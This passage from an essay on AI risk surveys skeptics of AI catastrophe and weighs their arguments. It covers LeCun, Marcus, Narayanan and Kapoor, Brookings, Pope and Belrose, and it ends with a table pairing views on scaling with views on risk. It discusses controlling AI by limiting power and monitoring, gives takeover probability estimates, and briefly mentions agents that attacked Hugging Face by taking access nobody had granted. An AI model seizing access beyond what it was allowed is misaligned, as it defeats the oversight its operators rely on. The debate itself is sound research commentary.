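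Much of LeCun's recent anger is about the harm that precautions could do. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024, he said that concentrating power in proprietary AI was a bigger danger than anything else (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (De Agostini, 2026) reports that he worries more about big companies shaping regulation to keep out competitors than about extinction. At the VivaTech conference, he compared people who want to restrict open models to those who resisted the printing press, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. These are good reasons to be careful about regulation, but they don't make the risk from AI any smaller.

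### Critics who draw other conclusions

Gary Marcus is at least as sceptical about language models as LeCun. In 2022 he published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, and he thinks AGI will need a return to systems that reason with symbols. Yet he signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and that May he urged the US Senate to require safety reviews before companies release AI widely, much as regulators do for drugs.

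Marcus doesn't see a contradiction between doubting language models and worrying about their risks. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (2023), he explained that his immediate worry was mediocre AI that is unreliable but used everywhere. To him, the faults of language models are a reason for regulation. He is mostly concerned with harms short of extinction, so his view doesn't establish the case for catastrophe as defined here. But he does show that people miss a lot when they conclude from AI's lack of intelligence that it isn't dangerous.

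Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take a calmer view of AI risk without assuming that language models will hit a limit. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes between inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people to use them. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign whole buildings and ways of working. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy for similar reasons, especially where mistakes have serious consequences and organizations will demand proof of reliability before handing over control.

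They also think that power matters more than intelligence. A very capable system can do little harm if people limit its access, monitor it and keep the authority to stop it, even if nobody has aligned its goals. They therefore object to the thought experiment in which a machine turns the world into paperclips. A system that misunderstood instructions so badly would fail at much smaller jobs first, and nobody would put it in charge of anything important.

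This is an objection to the power and correction steps, so it would still apply if scaling led to AGI. It's a better argument for low risk than any argument about tokens. Its weak point is the assumption that AI gets power mainly when organizations decide to grant it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took access that nobody had given them. AI companies are also adopting their own models much faster than hospitals or banks would, and fast adoption may matter most there. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the attack did limited damage, that better security would have stopped it, and that normal technologies improve by fixing such failures.

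Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) makes the clearest argument for giving AI catastrophe lower priority solely because AGI seems far off. It concedes that building AGI or superintelligence seems "extremely risky" until researchers make progress on misalignment, but argues that policymakers should spend most of their time on more urgent harms. To support theיew that AGI is remote, it cites LeCun, Marcus, the AAAI survey, and the poor returns from making models bigger.

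Much of that evidence was soon out of date. In July 2025, a month before GPT-5 came out, the article emphasized GPT-4.5's disappointing performance. It also found "not a shred of evidence" that agents were close to doing AI research at the level of a human technician. METR and Tadepalli disagree about how much of Anthropic's recent acceleration to credit to AI, but even Tadepalli's lower figure is some evidence that agents are close to that level.

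The article warns against arguments from exponential growth, including one in which Lake Michigan is filled by doubling the water every 18 months. After 60 years the lake bed looks almost dry, and 25 years later the lake is full. The article correctly objects that exponential growth can't continue forever in a finite system, but the lake is finite too and still fills up.

The argument depends on having plenty of time before AGI, so anyone who accepts it should become worried as soon as AGI looks near. LeCun's second argument doesn't depend on how far away AGI is, so it is harder to refute with a new benchmark result.

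Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, objects to the subject itself. He told *Libération* in October 2026 that "superintelligence" is a science-fiction term, and that the young people at AI companies who worry about it have little experience of real engineering (Cerf 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*). He may be right about some of them. But many experienced engineers, including LeCun, expect human-level machines, so people still need to work out what such machines would do.

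### Accepting scaling without expecting disaster

Some people think existing methods could lead to AGI and still rate the risk as low. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, criticized Yudkowsky in 2023 partly for greatly underrating the prospects of the current approach. Later that year, in *AI Is Easy to Control*, he and Nora Belrose put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1 per cent.

Pope and Belrose's reasoning partly resembles LeCun's. They argue that parents and employers can only reward or punish people from outside, while developers can see every number in a neural network and adjust all of them directly to encourage the behaviour they want. They also expect a model to learn human values early, because values appear throughout its training data and are simpler than many of the skills it has to learn.

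The usual reply is that people can see the numbers without understanding them, and that training can only correct behaviour that somebody has noticed. Scaling doesn't settle that dispute. Pope and Belrose think the process that makes language models capable also makes them easy to shape, so they see the success of scaling as fairly good news. LeCun, by contrast, combines a low estimate of the risk with a belief that scaling will fail.

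At the other extreme, Amodei expects existing methods to keep producing much more capable systems, and in 2025 he put the chance of things going really badly at 25 per cent. Each of the four combinations therefore has at least one serious advocate:

| | Rates the risk high | Rates the risk low |
|---|---|---|
| **Thinks scaled-up existing methods could reach AGI** | Amodei | Pope |
| **Doubts it** | Byrnes | LeCun |

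"Risk" in the table means extinction or a permanent loss of control, though Amodei's figure may cover a wider range of bad outcomes. One example in each cell is enough to show that the two views it combines are compatible. Byrnes is a counterexample to the claim that everyone who fears catastrophe must believe in scaling, and Pope is a counterexample to the converse.

The table includes only four people, so it doesn't show how common each combination is. It would look the same if 95 per cent of worried researchers agreed with Amodei about scaling and only a handful agreed with Byrnes. It also doesn't show that any of the four has good reasons, since people can hold two beliefs that don't fit together very well. Some critics are hard to place in it. Marcus wants strict regulation mainly because of other harms, and Narayanan and Kapoor would belong in the right-hand column whichever row they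 chose.
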